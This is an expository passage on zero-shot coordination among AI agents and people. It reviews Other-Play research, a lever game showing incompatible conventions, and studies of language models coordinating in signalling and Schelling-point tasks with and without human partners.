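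Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so its scores with other machines were a poor predictor of its scores with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from later work.

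### Repeat or switch

Two developers' agents may be incompatible even if both developers use Other-Play and this is common knowledge. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple game in which this can happen.

Two agents each choose between two levers in two rounds. In each round they score 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees which lever the other pulled. Without shared labels for the levers, they can only guess in the first round. If they happen to match, they can use that shared result in the second round by both *repeating* the lever they pulled or both *switching* to the other one. Either plan guarantees another match. If they don't match in the first round, they guess again.

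The plan to repeat the same lever and the plan to switch levers both average 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Relabelling the levers doesn't change these averages, so Other-Play ranks the plans equally. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate training runs produced the two plans about equally often. When an agent that repeats meets one that switches, they always fail in the second round if they succeeded in the first, so they average −0.5 in the second round.

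Treutlein and colleagues add a rule for breaking ties, and prove that agents who share the rule do as well as possible. In practice their rule was a randomly generated neural network that scored each plan. This works, but two developers would be unlikely to arrive at the same network independently. A preference for simple plans would be more natural, and would favour repeating. Developers who can agree on an arbitrary network have already agreed on part of the answer, so Treutlein and colleagues suggest that developers should be allowed to share only high-level ideas, not code or random numbers, though they admit that the line between the two is vague.

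If the training method is common knowledge, each developer thus knows what the other's agent is trying to achieve and that it won't rely on arbitrary labels. They can work out the agent's actual policy only if the method has a single best answer. Even then, both developers must recognise the same symmetries. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which adapts a cooperative cooking game, points out that Other-Play needs a list of symmetries beforehand and that the list changes with the layout of the kitchen. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) tries to learn the symmetries instead, including some that go beyond relabelling. Where all the options are symmetric, relabelling leaves agents nothing to coordinate on. For this case, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes letting agents see what their partner is attending to, which resembles the cue of joint presence in Clark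 and Marshall's account.

Another worry is that two teams might program the same method differently. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for a cooperative game called Yokai and trained eight sets of agents with each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their training partners. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the idea that a high-level agreement can be enough. But one team wrote all the versions by varying details of one program, and tested them in only one game.

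### A light that means cat, or dog

Language models don't fit the assumption that agents share no labels. They read a description of the game in words and can use any word that stands out. They have also learned from much of the same text, so one might expect the same things to stand out to them.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this in nine small games, and studied one called Cat and Dog most closely. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob doesn't. She can switch a light on or leave it off, which costs nothing, or remove the wall at a cost of 5. Bob then scores 10 for the pair by naming the animal correctly and −10 by getting it wrong. (Alice can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.)

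The players score 10 if "on" means "cat" to both of them, and −10 if it means "cat" to one and "dog" to the other. If Alice removes the wall, they score 5, provided that Bob names what he sees. She should rely on the light only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob will read it as she intends. Nothing in the game gives her reason to expect one code over the other, so she should remove the wall.

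The instructions told the agents to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. Mixed pairs still scored well below 5. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that neither code had any inherent advantage, but used "on" for "cat" because that seemed usual. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "on" for "dog" the natural convention. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than choose the wrong code. It turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

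If coordination depends on a shared design, copies should have an advantage. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself, because it consistently used the same code in both roles. Hayler and colleagues then told several models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. When the two smaller models saw a dog, they removed the wall around 50 per cent of the time, down from over 95 per cent.

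An agent can reasonably rely more on a convention when its partner is a copy of itself, but only if it has a convention. These models behaved as if their common design guaranteed a convention, which it mostly didn't. They failed to assess the common basis, as Chater predicted, although they did so by presuming too much in common with another machine. Hayler and colleagues caution that the results can't fully separate poor reasoning about the partner from a failure to notice that there is no convention.

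Newer models and longer reasoning haven't reliably fixed this. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but had the opposite effect on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Changing "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue", or translating the instructions into German, also changed what models did, though the payoffs were the same.

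The words that describe a game can create a second basis for coordination that competes with the first. In another game, agents could match by following either a cue in the description, such as a red arrow, or a cue in the payoffs. Either cue would work if all the agents followed it, but the programs that the models wrote for the game chose between them inconsistently. People had the same trouble at East Anglia when nearness favoured one disc and the payoffs favoured another.

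### Agreeing without trying to

Two models may give the same answer because they have learned the same habits or because each has predicted the other's answer. Asking each model the same question with and without a partner is a simple way to distinguish these explanations.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested language models on questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in each of Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one condition, the model just picked an option. In another, it was told in the prompt that it had been paired with another language model and that both would score only if they chose the same option. The main tests used seven open models from 2024 and 2025, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, and each model answered each question 90 times.

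The table shows the matching index multiplied by the number of options, averaged over 14 questions in each city. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. Each model family's column pools the answers of its largest models.

| Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
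| Nottingham, just picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People hardly agreed at all until they tried to match, and then their scores rose by 0.73 and 0.98. The models agreed a good deal from the start, and trying to match added between 0.15 and 0.29. Most of their agreement therefore seems to come from habits they already shared, which is unsurprising when the answers come from repeated runs of two or three related models. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people were clearly ahead in Nottingham. (Their text also puts people ahead there within each family, which doesn't fit the figures for Llama.)

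On one question, the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People scored 1.46 when picking. They scored 4.33 when trying to match, because nearly everyone switched to money. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when trying to match, and their most common answer was chocolate.

The models often chose the first option on the list, explaining that another language model would probably do the same. This may have hurt coordination, because the researchers had shuffled the list between runs, so the first option in one run could be last in another. A model that reasons this way is treating the order it sees as common knowledge. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000. GPT-oss-120B did no better with more reasoning,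 which often ended in an arbitrary choice.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), models from four different families never cooperated when they played a Stag Hunt without messages. In a second setting, which the paper calls a coalition, models cooperated 52.2 per cent of the time without messages and always did with them. The paper infers that models from the same family may share habits that help them coordinate, possibly because of similar training. Similarity can also hinder coordination. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) distinguishes games in which copies of a model must do the same thing from those in which they must take different roles. In a game of the second kind, two copies that meet in a narrow tunnel and reason identically will both go or both wait.

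### What a model can share with a person

Language models have learned a lot about human culture from text, but they don't always use it to coordinate. When people tried to match each other's choice among five times of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Aharon and colleagues then told each model that it was from Nottingham and that its partner was another human from Nottingham. The models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74. They had evidently already learned what such people would choose, but needed the prompt to identify that knowledge as the relevant common ground.

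A model can also rely too heavily on the hint. With the same kind of prompt and a high level of reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often picked 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, but people in Nottingham mostly chose 2000.

Models that match each other well would not necessarily match people. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match each other mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. Models told to choose the option least like the others scored 2.86 by choosing Ontario, the only one outside the United States. A person paired with a model would therefore usually have failed to match.

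Aharon and colleagues estimated the effect of mixing people and models by drawing answers from both. With GPT-oss-120B and the plain prompt, the index for trying to match fell below the human score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The prompt about local culture reduced the drops to 0.09 and 0.49. Half the pairs in an even mixture are two people or two models, so the drop for mixed pairs alone was probably larger. If the model matched itself as often as people matched each other, a mixed pair in Amsterdam would score about 1.85 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.77, worse than chance.

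The same model did much better in a tacit bargaining game. In the Bargaining Table, two players see discs of different values on a nine-by-nine board, and each separately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Aharon and colleagues combined the model's choices with those that 93 students had made in an earlier experiment.

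| First player, with a student as second player | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| A GPT-oss model | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| A rule that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| A rule that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

The model and a student did better than two students, probably because the model mostly respected nearness, a cue that people also use. A simple rule based on nearness did better still, so the result doesn't require simulated negotiation. Model size mattered more than reasoning time. With the plain prompt, the students' average rose from 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss model to 32.0 with the larger one, while longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

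In both comparisons the human answers came from earlier experiments, so nobody was trying to coordinate with a machine. People might choose differently if they knew their partner was a language model, and the model would then have to anticipate that. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a partial substitute for live tests in Hanabi, using simulated players trained on more than 100,000 human games. Pairing an agent with these players can show whether it fits the way people already play, but not how people would adapt to it.

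### Giving both agents the same page

Hayler and colleagues address the problem by giving every agent the same short text about how to coordinate, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. The text states general principles rather than the answer to a particular game, much as developers in zero-shot coordination agree on a training method. With such a text, the models consistently took the safe option in Cat and Dog and scored 5. Results also improved in a range of other games, and principles found by an automatic search could do better than those the researchers wrote.

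Part of Chater's problem therefore looks easier than he expected, since a page of text can supply some of the common reasoning he thought builders would have to put in laboriously. But Cat and Dog is a favourable case, because once Alice removes the wall, any sensible Bob can name the animal, whether or not he has read the text. In the lever game, an agent that follows the principle and pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing if its partner has never seen the principle and pulls one of the other nine.
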